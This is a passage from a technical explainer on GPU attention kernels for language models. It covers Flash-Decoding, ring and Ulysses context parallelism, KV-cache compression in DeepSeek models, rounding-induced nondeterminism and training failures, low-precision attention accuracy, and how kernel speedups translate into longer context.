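This is the merge rule for online softmax, with m and l combined into L = m + log l. In the earlier example with four keys, the two blocks have outputs of 18.81 and 39.53, and their values of L are 3.127 and 5.049. The combined L is 5.185, which gives the blocks weights of 0.128 and 0.872, and the merged output is 36.88, as before. The merge adds little traffic because each chunk's result is much smaller than its keys and values. With d = 128, the keys and values for a chunk of 512 tokens contain 131,072 numbers, while the result for one query head contains 129.

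On CodeLlama-34B, a model for writing code, Flash-Decoding made generation up to 8 times as fast at context lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. The attention step alone was up to 50 times as fast as with FlashAttention. The GPU read the same cache and did nearly the same arithmetic, so the gain came from using idle processors, and this method cannot add more speed once they are all busy. Dao, Haziza and colleagues also found that attention time was roughly constant up to 32,000 tokens. Their benchmark used only two key-value heads, and an A100 can read the cache for 32,000 tokens in about 20 microseconds, so fixed overheads probably hid the growth seen in the vLLM measurements.

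Splitting the cache has since become standard. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention for Inference*, the compiler automatically produces a Flash-Decoding kernel when the query is very short. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs*, reached 85% of peak memory bandwidth with a decode kernel for AMD's newest data-centre GPUs. On NVIDIA GPUs, Colfax Research's *Optimization diaries* notes that FlashAttention-4's decode kernel still waits for one block's softmax before starting on the next block's scores, and describes a way to overlap the two.

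Some developers avoid splitting because changing the number of chunks changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that use a kernel that keeps each sequence on one processor. A second kernel spreads the last few sequences over several processors but adds the terms in the same order as the first.

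### Passing keys and values around a ring of GPUs

For a large model, the key-value cache of a long context does not fit on one GPU. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads with d = 128, so the cache for a million tokens takes up 516 GB. Context parallelism divides the sequence among several GPUs, and each stores and processes its own part.

In *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023) arranged the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU starts with the queries, keys and values for its own block of tokens. It computes attention between its queries and the keys and values it currently has, while sending those keys and values to the next GPU and receiving another block from the previous one. After as many rounds as there are GPUs, each GPU has compared its queries with every key. The blocks reach each GPU in a different order, but the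 merge rule gives the same result in any order, apart from rounding.

The transfers cost no extra time if they finish before the arithmetic does. For a block of c tokens, one round takes 4dc² operations and moves 4cd bytes. If a GPU does F operations per second and the link carries B bytes per second, the condition is

4dc²/F ≥ 4cd/B, or c ≥ F/B

This is the ridge point again, with the link's bandwidth in place of HBM's. A100s need blocks of about 1,000 tokens over NVLink, the fast connection within a server, but about 25,000 over the InfiniBand network that Liu and colleagues considered. Long sequences meet this condition easily. But a faster kernel raises F, so it needs larger blocks or a faster link.

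A causal mask makes it harder to divide the work evenly, because later tokens attend to more keys. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cuts the sequence into 2P chunks for P GPUs, pairs each chunk with the one equally far from the other end, and gives each GPU one pair. With two GPUs, the four chunks need work in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. One GPU gets the first and last chunks and the other gets the middle two, so each does 8 units of work.

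### Dividing the heads instead

DeepSpeed-Ulysses, another form of context parallelism, avoids the merge by having the GPUs exchange data just before attention, so that each has the whole sequence for some of the heads. Each GPU then runs an ordinary attention kernel, and a second exchange restores the division by tokens. This takes two collective exchanges instead of a chain of transfers, but it cannot use more GPUs than there are heads. Developers can also combine the methods. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, with Ulysses for full-attention layers and a ring for layers that attend only to nearby tokens.

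*Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) reduces the method's memory use by exchanging and processing a few heads at a time and reusing the same buffers. For a model with 64 heads on eight GPUs, this cuts the memory for attention's intermediate results by 87.5%. The paper also breaks down the memory still needed after FlashAttention has removed the score matrix. Per token and per unit of model width, attention needs about 16 bytes, the feed-forward layer 25, and computing the loss over the whole vocabulary 240. All three grow linearly with sequence length, and programs can compute the last two piece by piece.

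The table lists the longest sequences that fit in memory during training.

| Model and hardware | Method | Longest sequence (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, 8 A100s | Standard attention | 2,000 |
| 7B model, 8 A100s | Memory-efficient attention | 16,000 |
| 7B model, 8 A100s | The same, with the feed-forward layer also in blocks | 32,000 |
| 7B model, 8 A100s | Ring Attention | 256,000 |
| 7B model, 32 A100s | Ring Attention | 4.1 million |
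| 3B model, 1,024 TPUs | Ring Attention | 16.4 million |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 H100s | Untied Ulysses | 5 million |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 H100s | Untied Ulysses | 8 million |

Liu and colleagues also write of training on more than 100 million tokens, but 16.4 million is the longest sequence in their results.

A sequence that fits in memory may still take too much computation to train on. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, they stopped at 512,000 tokens because of their computing budget. For Llama-3-8B, the attention in one forward and backward pass over a single 5-million-token sequence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s running at FlashAttention-3's best speed would need over an hour to do this.

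### Context parallelism when the model is in use

Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 405B on a ring of servers. With 128 H100s, prefill took 3.8 seconds for 128,000 tokens and 77 seconds for a million. The GPUs reached 63% of their peak speed, and 93% of the speed of a single GPU running FlashAttention-3. Splitting the work therefore slowed each GPU only slightly, but a prompt about 8 times as long still took 20 times as long to process.

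In later turns of a conversation, a short new prompt meets a long cache that is already spread over the servers. It can then be cheaper to send the queries around the ring and leave the keys and values in place. If T of the tokens are new and P are in the cache, the queries take up less space when

T/(T + P) ≤ 2 × key-value heads / query heads

For Llama 3 405B, with 8 key-value heads and 128 query heads, the threshold is 12.5%. In practice, sending the queries was faster only when less than about 5% of the tokens were new, because each server also had to return partial outputs to the server the queries came from.

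The ring slowed decode, the extreme case in which there is only one new token. With 128,000 tokens of context, one server with eight GPUs took 46 ms per output token, two servers took 60 ms, and four took 71 ms. On four servers, each GPU had a quarter of the cache to read, and its attention kernel took 15 microseconds instead of 39. But sending queries and partial outputs between servers brought the attention step to 239 microseconds per layer. Context parallelism makes room for a longer cache and speeds up prefill, but it did not speed up generation in this system. Yang and colleagues recommend running prefill and decode on separately configured servers.

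### Making the cache smaller

Decode kernels already read the cache at close to full bandwidth, so the main way to speed up decode is to reduce how much data they read. Reducing any factor in the formula for cache size does this. Most of these methods change the model itself, so developers have to train it accordingly.

**Fewer key-value heads.** In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 405B has 16 query heads for each key-value head, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be without sharing. Sharing also raises the arithmetic intensity from 1 to 16 operations per byte, because the kernel uses each key and value for 16 queries.

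**One short vector for all heads.** Multi-head latent attention stores a single compressed vector c for each token in each layer. As Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *SnapMLA*, each head i has one matrix that turns c into a key, W_i c, and another that turns it into a value. The kernel never has to compute the keys, because

q · (W_i c) = (W_iᵀ q) · c

It multiplies the query by W_iᵀ once and then compares the result directly with the cached vectors. The values work in a similar way. In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 numbers, and another 64 encode the token's position. With 61 layers and 16-bit numbers, the cache takes 70,272 bytes per token.

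All 128 heads of DeepSeek-V3 use the same cached vector, so the intensity rises to about 240 operations per byte, close to the H100's ridge point of 295. For such models, arithmetic speed matters in decode too.

Zhang and colleagues stored the compressed vector in 8-bit numbers, which made decoding up to 1.91 times as fast. They kept the position numbers in 16 bits because these cover a much wider range and had far larger rounding errors in 8 bits.

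DeepSeek-V4 combines several tokens into one cache entry by taking a weighted average, with weights that the model learns to compute. About half of its layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and most of the others store one for every 128. The most recent 128 tokens also remain available uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, the smaller model, V4-Flash, needs a cache 7% the size of its predecessor V3.2's, and the larger model needs one 10% the size. Both caches are about 2% the size of the cache in a common setup with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers.

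*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which only four layers store cache entries that accumulate over the whole context. Other layers reuse these entries. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers, which take 288 bytes in a 4-bit format with scaling factors. Another 68 bytes per entry hold a short key that the model uses to select which entries to read. The total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

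The next table shows how DeepSeek's cache shrank. The V3.2 figure comes from three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) and has been converted to decimal units.

| Model | Main change to the cache | Bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | Grouped-query attention | 389,000 | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70,272 | 70 GB |
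| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8-bit numbers | 48,000 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several tokens per entry | about 3,500 | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Entries shared between layers, 4-bit numbers | 890 | 0.9 GB |

V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash on most tests with a cache a quarter the size. But the newer model is also about twice as large and had more training data, so these results do not prove that the compression is harmless.

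Paging, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces wasted memory without changing the model. Servers used to reserve a continuous stretch of memory long enough for the longest text each conversation might reach, and much of it stayed empty. With paging, a server assigns memory in small blocks as the conversation grows, and the attention kernel looks up where each block is. Compressed caches need a more complicated version because different layers store different numbers of entries for the same text. In DeepSeek-V4, the smallest possible block covers 128 tokens and contains 32 entries for one type of layer and one entry for the other.

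### What a better kernel can still save

For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, the kernel affects some of the four main resource demands of attention over 131,072 tokens much more than others. The prefill times in the table assume the best published speeds of FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3, and the improved decode time assumes a perfect kernel that reads the cache at full bandwidth.

| Cost | Before | With a better exact kernel | Growth with context length |
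|---|---|---|---|
| Storing one layer's scores in prefill | 1.1 TB | none | was quadratic |
| Attention arithmetic in prefill | 13 s | 6 s | quadratic |
| Reading the cache for each output token | 5.7 ms | 5.1 ms | linear |
| Storing the cache | 17.2 GB | 17.2 GB | linear |

Generating a reply of 1,000 tokens from this context takes about 12 seconds. A perfect attention kernel would save 0.6 seconds of that, while an 8-bit cache saves 2.5.

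## When rounding makes exact attention inexact

Online softmax is exact in real-number arithmetic, but a GPU rounds to a fixed number of digits after nearly every operation, so two correct kernels can return slightly different outputs for the same input. The difference is usually harmless, but in a few cases rounding has ruined training runs, and in one 8-bit kernel it made a model lose most of its ability to find a fact in a long text.

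### Why the order of additions matters

When a computer rounds every sum, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250, which loses the last digits of the smaller number.

Suppose the softmax denominator for a row of eight keys is summed in the same format. The first key has the largest score, so its exponential is 1 after subtracting the maximum. Each of the other seven has an exponential of 0.004, so the exact sum is 1.028.

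| How the program adds | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, largest term first | 1.00 after every step | 1.00 |
| Two chunks of four keys | 1.00 and 0.016 | 1.02 |
| Four chunks of two keys | 1.00, 0.008, 0.008 and 0.008 | 1.03 |
| One pass, largest term last | 0.028 before the last step | 1.03 |

In the first row, each 0.004 is too small to change the running sum, so all seven are lost to rounding. Adding the small terms together first gives a total large enough to change the sum.

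Real kernels keep the running sums in 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so these differences are much smaller. The softmax weights are less precise because the kernel rounds each one, e^(s_j − m), to 16 bits before multiplying it by V. A different block order can change the running maximum m, and therefore whether each weight rounds up or down.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

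People often blame irreproducible answers on GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on that order. In its test, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave identical bits. (FlashAttention's backward pass is an exception, which is why FlashAttention-4 has a deterministic mode.)

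The number of other requests on the server changes from one request to the next, and kernels divide a sum differently depending on the batch size. A server might split a conversation's cache into four chunks when it is quiet and two when it is busy. In the example above, four chunks would give 1.03 and two would give 1.02.

Such a small difference can change which token the model chooses when two candidates have almost the same probability, and everything after that token may then change too. Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-235B 1,000 times on the same input, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changed answers,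 especially in reasoning models, where an early difference can alter the whole chain of thought.

The remedy for attention is to fix the size of the chunks instead of their number, so that the division depends only on the length of the text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that does this, with FlashAttention-3 among the supported kernels. Reproducible inference is slower: in Thinking Machines Lab figures quoted in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a test took 26 seconds by default and 55 in deterministic mode, or 42 with a better attention kernel. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that such kernels slow down all requests, including those that do not need reproducible answers. They propose verifying the output of ordinary kernels instead.

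Rounding differences also affect reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to train the model. If the two round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens, though the training method may assume the probabilities are identical. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte on Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training became unstable when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Reweighting the data to correct for it helped. With deterministic inference, the mismatch fell to zero and training was stable.

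### How large the deviation is

*Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia et al., 2024) compared FlashAttention and standard attention each against a 64-bit reference. In bfloat16, FlashAttention's largest error was about ten times that of standard attention. The difference between the two methods grew with sequence length and shrank with larger tiles, which fits the hypothesis that each rescaling of the running sums adds some error.

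They measured this with their own version of the algorithm, which let them change the precision of each step. Shah and colleagues found the opposite with the released kernels. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error of FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 was 1.7 times smaller than that of standard attention. Those kernels keep the scores in 32-bit numbers on the chip, while the standard version rounds them before writing them to memory. So which method is more accurate depends on which intermediate results the program rounds.

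Golden and colleagues also trained a text-to-image model with each method. The weights of the two models drifted apart during training, but no faster than those of two models that started from different random weights. The drift was 2 to 5 times smaller than between models trained in 16-bit and 32-bit precision. These results are only indirect evidence that the deviation is harmless, because the researchers did not compare the quality of the finished models.

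### How biased rounding made training fail

For more than two years, developers reported that small GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in bfloat16 could fail suddenly after several thousand steps, with the loss shooting up. Standard attention or 32-bit numbers prevented the failure. In October 2025, Qiu and Yao traced it to its source in a 12-layer model with sequences of 1,024 tokens. They replayed the same training data in the same order while changing one part of the computation at a time:

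- Processing the whole sequence as a single tile did not help, which ruled out tiling as the cause.
- Using FlashAttention only in the second layer was enough to make training fail, and using standard attention only in that layer was enough to prevent the failure.
- Computing the attention output O in 32-bit numbers prevented the failure, even when they did this for only six of the 12 heads.

The output matters in the backward pass because FlashAttention computes D_i, the correction term in the softmax gradient, as the dot product of dO_i and O_i. An error in O therefore becomes an error in D. Let ε_i be the error in D for token i, x_i the token's input vector, and a_i the average of the keys, weighted by that token's attention. The resulting error in the gradient of W_Q, the matrix that produces the queries, is

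(correct gradient) − (computed gradient) = (1/√d) Σ ε_i a_iᵀ x_i

Each term is a matrix, a_iᵀ x_i, multiplied by a number, ε_i. Qiu and Yao found that the matrices were very similar across tokens and training steps, and that the sum of the ε_i was consistently positive in the 100 or so steps before the failure. The errors therefore kept pushing the weights in the same direction until some weights grew abnormally large and training collapsed. The errors would mostly have cancelled if the matrices had pointed in unrelated directions or the ε_i had been positive as often as negative.

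The bias in ε came from a special case in the softmax. When two keys tie for a row's largest score, both get a weight of exactly 1 before normalisation. The kernel then adds two unmodified bfloat16 values from V. In the affected components of V, most values were negative. The sum of two negative values often needs one more binary digit than bfloat16 has, which puts it exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Small negative contributions from other tokens then push it past the halfway point, so it always rounds to the more negative number.

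In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399. It lies between the bfloat16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875 and is slightly closer to the second, since their midpoint is −4.703125. It therefore rounds to −4.71875, which gives a negative error. When the extra digit is zero, the rounding error is positive but much smaller, so the errors do not cancel. The gradient dO was also mostly negative in these components, and multiplying it by a negative error in O made ε positive.

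Their fix changes the number the kernel subtracts from the scores. If the largest score in a row is positive and occurs more than once, the kernel subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice the maximum. If the repeated maximum is negative, the kernel subtracts zero. Every exponential is then below 1, which avoids the special case. Like any shift of the scores, this leaves the output unchanged in exact arithmetic. With the fix, the small model trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimisers, and a larger GPT-2 trained for 100,000 steps. Qiu and Yao did not test modern large models or 8-bit training.

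### An 8-bit kernel that lost the planted fact

Tiling, a better loop order and better scheduling speed up attention without changing the function it computes, and FlashAttention-4's polynomial approximation of the exponential barely changes it. Lower-precision kernels store the inputs with fewer digits because tensor cores can multiply such numbers faster. These kernels still score every permitted pair of tokens, but rounding can change the result enough to affect the model's answers.

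Rounding a number to E4M3, the usual 8-bit format for attention, can change it by about 6%, compared with 0.4% for bfloat16. But the worst documented loss of accuracy came from the additions rather than the format. Kübler and colleagues hid a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens and asked a model running on Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, to retrieve it. The model found the fact 91% of the time with 16-bit attention, but only 13% of the time with 8-bit FlashAttention-3.

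The cause was the sum that multiplies the softmax weights by V, which has one term for every token in the context. According to its documentation, a Hopper tensor core adds 8-bit products in 32-bit precision, but in practice it loses some of those digits during long sums. At 131,072 tokens, the average weight is 2⁻¹⁷ of the total. A true 32-bit accumulator has 24 binary digits, but one with fewer than about 17 drops contributions of that size once the running sum is near its final value. The same kernel could therefore pass a test on short texts and fail on long ones.

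Kübler and colleagues fixed this with two-level accumulation. The tensor cores add up only a short stretch at a time, and the kernel adds each partial result to a running total in a true 32-bit register. Accuracy rose to 89%. The extra registers slow down prefill, especially for models with a head dimension of 256. In one such model, the part of the prefill time that grows with the square of the length was about 1.6 times as large as with 16-bit attention. Blackwell GPUs do not have the accumulation problem.

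This is the clearest case of a kernel directly changing a model's long-context ability, since the model's weights stayed the same. But the kernel reduced that ability, and the repair only restored accuracy to roughly its original level.

With the fix in place, Kübler and colleagues ran a harder test, OpenAI's MRCR, which requires a model to retrieve information from a long, multi-round conversation. The table shows how much of the 16-bit score remained with 8-bit attention and an 8-bit cache, averaged over all tested lengths. Where there are two figures, they are for model versions with 16-bit and 8-bit weights.

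| Model | GPU generation | Longest input (tokens) | Share of the 16-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Hopper | 128,000 | 97–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hopper | 256,000 | 94% and 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Blackwell | 256,000 | 93% and 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hopper | 1 million | about 100% |

These averages can hide differences at particular lengths. On the longest inputs, Qwen3.5's results varied visibly and Qwen3-30B fell further behind its 16-bit version. The Llama result is also weak evidence about the longest inputs, because Kurtić, Goin and Marques report in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* that the 16-bit model itself scored below 10% at 128,000 tokens. On maths, science and coding problems with long written answers, 8-bit attention lowered scores by at most about 2 percentage points. All these tests used the simplest setting, which doesn't adjust the 8-bit scale to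 the model. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored slightly lower at every length in that setting, and Kübler and colleagues recommend calibrating the scale in such cases.

Kurtić and colleagues tested TurboQuant, which compresses the stored cache but does not do the attention arithmetic in low precision. It stores keys and values in 3 or 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits before computing attention. For Qwen3-30B on MRCR, the average score was 45.8% with a 16-bit cache, 42.3% with a 4-bit cache and 31.2% with a 3-bit cache. Most of the 3-bit loss occurred between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. TurboQuant makes room for more context, but the conversion takes time, and in offline tests throughput fell to 66–80% of the 16-bit level.

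### What 4-bit attention gains and loses

Blackwell's tensor cores multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. A 4-bit number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Groups of 16 or 32 numbers share a scaling factor to cover a wider range.

The fourfold gain in the matrix products does not carry over to attention as a whole. *MpFA* compared three kernels against 16-bit FlashAttention-4 at 64,000 tokens. All three used 4-bit numbers for QKᵀ, but they used different formats for the product of the softmax weights P and the values V.

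| Format for PV | Expected speedup from the matrix products | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.00× | 0.87× |
| 8-bit | 2.67× | 1.38× |
| 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.11× |

The all-4-bit kernel was slower than the 16-bit one because the softmax produces the attention weights, P, in the middle of the computation. Before the second matrix product can begin, the kernel has to find the largest weight in each group of 16, compute a scaling factor, convert the weights to 4 bits and move them from tensor memory to shared memory. The 8-bit version needs no group scaling for P, and the tensor cores can read P directly from tensor memory. Its matrix products took 63% fewer cycles, but the whole kernel took only 28% fewer because it still had to compute the softmax's exponentials, maxima and sums.

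Rounding to 4 bits also reduced accuracy. MpFA includes a correction that recovers part of the loss, and the remaining loss was largest on a long-context test. That test is a set of questions from the RULER benchmark, with the texts padded to 64,000 tokens. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit QKᵀ, 8-bit PV | The same, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
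| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 75.7 | 65.3 | 73.6 |
| Questions on long texts | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Questions on long texts | Qwen3-14B | 65.6 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 60.7 |

A few components of the queries and keys are large for nearly every token. They set the scaling factor for their whole group, which leaves too little precision for the other numbers. MpFA corrects for this by subtracting the average query and key before rounding, then adding the missing part back to the scores. It does this on the tensor cores, which have spare capacity, and the correction slows the kernel by about 2%. The corrected kernel was still about 1.3 times as fast as 16-bit FlashAttention-4 in prefill, but the time to the first output token at 128,000 tokens improved by a factor of only 1.14 to 1.16. With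 this speedup, both models lost almost 5 percentage points on long texts.

*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* describes an all-4-bit kernel that avoids most of the softmax bottleneck. Since each weight will be rounded to one of eight values, the kernel picks the value with a simple linear function of the score and skips most of the exact exponentials. It ran up to 2.13 times as fast as a 16-bit kernel, not counting the time to convert Q, K and V. On random inputs, the output had a relative error of about 34%. This error can do less harm in real models than the figure suggests. An image classifier with 4,096 tokens per image scored 88.5% on 200 images with either kernel. The fast path does not support causal masks, so this result does not carry over to models that generate text.

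### Low-precision attention in training

Developers already train large models with 8-bit attention. PyTorch's *Low Precision Flash Attention 4* describes a version of FlashAttention-4 that Meta uses to train its advertising model. This 8-bit version is up to 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version in the forward pass and 1.52 times in the backward pass.

Four-bit training is harder. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, every training run with 4-bit softmax weights and values diverged, so its distributed training runs keep both in 8 bits. *FLAMIA* uses 4-bit numbers only to compute the attention scores. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion training tokens, the final loss was 2.392 with 16-bit attention, 2.397 with 8-bit attention and 2.406 with 4-bit attention scores. Average results on five tasks were 58.3%, 57.4% and 58.1%, respectively. The training sequences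 were only about 2,000 tokens long, so the test did not cover the long sums that caused problems on Hopper.

A low-precision kernel can look accurate in a single step and still ruin training. In one *FLAMIA* experiment, the forward pass handled blocks along the edge of the causal mask differently from the backward pass. The query gradient pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the correct gradient, but the size of the gradient grew from 0.5 to 200,000 during training. In another experiment, approximating the exponentials only in the forward pass made training diverge within 500 steps.

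Shared scaling factors can also let information past the causal mask. If a later token has the largest value in its group, it sets the scaling factor and so affects how the earlier tokens' values round. Information about the later token leaks into earlier outputs, even though the mask gives that token a weight of zero.

*FLAMIA* tested this with small models that predict text byte by byte. Models trained with a leaking 4-bit kernel reached a loss of 0.811–0.827, apparently better than the 0.852 of a 16-bit model. When the same models ran with exact attention, their loss rose to 0.888–0.940, worse than the 0.862 of a model trained without the leak. They had apparently learned to use leaked information about the next bytes, which is not available when generating new text. *FLAMIA* prevents this leak by giving each key its own scaling factor in the blocks that the edge of the mask crosses. The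 forward pass then takes 17% longer at 4,096 tokens but only 4% longer at 32,768, where such blocks are a smaller share of the work.

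## How much extra context a faster kernel buys

If a new kernel makes attention k times as fast, a developer can train on sequences k times as long without increasing the training time per token. The gain is smaller for someone waiting for a model to process a single prompt, which can be at most √k times as long for the same wait. Both results come from counting the operations in a forward pass. The count applies to training and prefill but not to decode, where speed depends on reading the KV cache.

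### The cost of one token

Take a model with P parameters, L layers and width D. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for 2P operations. In each layer, attention adds 4D operations, counting all heads, for every key that the token attends to. With a causal mask, the average token in a sequence of N attends to about N/2 keys, so the average cost of a token is

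2P + 2LDN

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used this formula but dropped the second term from its training estimates, because the term is small when N is well below 12D and most of the training sequences had only 1,024 tokens. *CWM* (2025), which describes a coding model, derives 6LDN operations per token for attention in training. That is three times the forward-pass count, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations.

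The two terms are equal at the crossover length

C = P/(LD)

For an 8-billion-parameter model with L = 32 and D = 4,096, C is about 61,000 tokens, and each term is 16 billion operations per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model with L = 80 and D = 8,192, C is about 107,000 tokens. The N/8D rule quoted earlier gives shorter lengths because it also counts the masked half of the score matrix.

### Large models, small models and mixtures of experts

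The formula needs two adjustments for some newer models. The first is to D. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) shows that the attention term depends on the number of query heads times the head dimension, which can differ from the width of the token vector.

The second adjustment is for mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many alternative versions, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The operation count then depends on the active parameters, which are the ones a token uses. Attention still compares each token with all earlier ones, so it makes up a larger share of the work.

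The table applies the formula to dimensions from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), with d = 128 for every head.

| Model | Active parameters | Layers | Attention width | Crossover (tokens) | Attention's share at 8,192 tokens | Share at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 61,000 | 12% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 107,000 | 7% | 55% |
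| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 196,000 | 4% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 61,000 | 12% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 94 | 8,192 | 29,000 | 22% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 48 | 4,096 | 15,000 | 35% | 90% |

Qwen3-235B-A22B has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it uses fewer per token and has more layers. Its crossover therefore comes at less than half the length, so a faster attention kernel helps it more.

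Designers can also move the crossover the other way. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) finds that attention takes the vast majority of operations at 128,000 tokens. It recommends giving models built for such lengths more parameters and fewer heads, both of which raise C.

### Two answers for the same speedup

If attention runs k times as fast and everything else stays the same, the time per token is proportional to 2P + 2LDN/k.

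**Fixed cost per token.** A developer who trains on a set number of tokens can afford any sequence length that keeps the cost per token the same. If N′ is the new length,

2P + 2LDN′/k = 2P + 2LDN, so N′ = kN

The parameter term cancels, so the result holds for any model and any starting length. With k = 2, the 8-billion-parameter model's context can grow from 61,000 tokens to 122,000. The run then has half as many sequences, each twice as long. Dao was referring to this case when he wrote that FlashAttention-2, which is twice as fast as its predecessor, would allow training on 16,000 tokens for the same price as 8,000 before.

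**Fixed time for one prompt.** A longer prompt costs more per token and also has more tokens. The total time is proportional to N(1 + N/C), so the new length satisfies

N′(1 + N′/kC) = N(1 + N/C)

If the prompt starts at the crossover length C and k = 2, the equation becomes r + r²/2 = 2, where r = N′/C. The solution is r = √5 − 1, or about 1.24, so the prompt can grow by 24%, to about 75,000 tokens.

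Speeding up attention gains almost nothing for prompts far below the crossover, because attention takes so little of the time. The gain approaches √k for prompts far above it, where attention takes nearly all the time. The table shows how much longer a prompt the 8-billion-parameter model could process in the same time. The last column assumes attention takes no time.

| Starting length (tokens) | k = 1.4 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Free attention |
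|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 32,768 | 9% | 17% | 31% | 54% |
| 61,000 | 11% | 24% | 46% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 14% | 31% | 66% | 215% |
| 1 million | 18% | 40% | 94% | 1,638% |

Even if attention took no time, the model could only double a 61,000-token prompt without taking longer to process it, because every extra token must still pass through the other layers. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, attention begins to take more time than the other layers at a shorter prompt length, so doubling attention speed at 61,000 tokens would allow a 31% longer prompt in the same time, instead of 24%.

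### Checking the model against real training runs

The calculated crossover length, at which attention and the other layers take equal time, holds only if both use the hardware equally well. If attention reaches only half the utilisation of the other layers, it takes twice as long as its operation count suggests, and the crossover comes at half the calculated length.

Training times for GPT-2 small show how far off the assumption was in 2022. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues needed 2.7 days at 1,024 tokens, 3.0 at 2,048 and 3.6 at 4,096. These times lie on a straight line, as the formula predicts for a fixed number of training tokens:

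training time = 2.4 days + 0.3 days × (N/1,024)

On this line, attention would take as long as everything else at about 8,200 tokens. For a model of this size (124 million parameters, 12 layers, width 768), attention needs as many operations as everything else at about 13,500 tokens, so it ran at roughly 60% of the speed of the rest. Some of the difference comes from recomputing the attention scores in the backward pass, which this count leaves out.

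The same line can also be used to check the rule that N′ = kN. Megatron-LM took 4.7 days at 1,024 tokens. If the line continues that far, FlashAttention would take the same time at about 7,900 tokens, which is 7.7 times the length. Dao and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 7.6 times for GPT-2's attention, but against PyTorch's implementation rather than Megatron-LM's, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the comparison shows that k can be large even when the overall speedup is modest. Training at the original length became only 1.7 times as fast because attention was just one part of the work.

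Unequal utilisation also explains why switching to FlashAttention-2 made training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1.29 times as fast at 8,192 tokens. If attention and the other layers had equal utilisation, the formula gives a training speedup of only 1.13 times from doubling the speed of attention (for 24 layers and a width of 2,048). If attention starts at 40% of the speed of the other layers, which fits the first FlashAttention's low utilisation, the same doubling gives 1.28 times.

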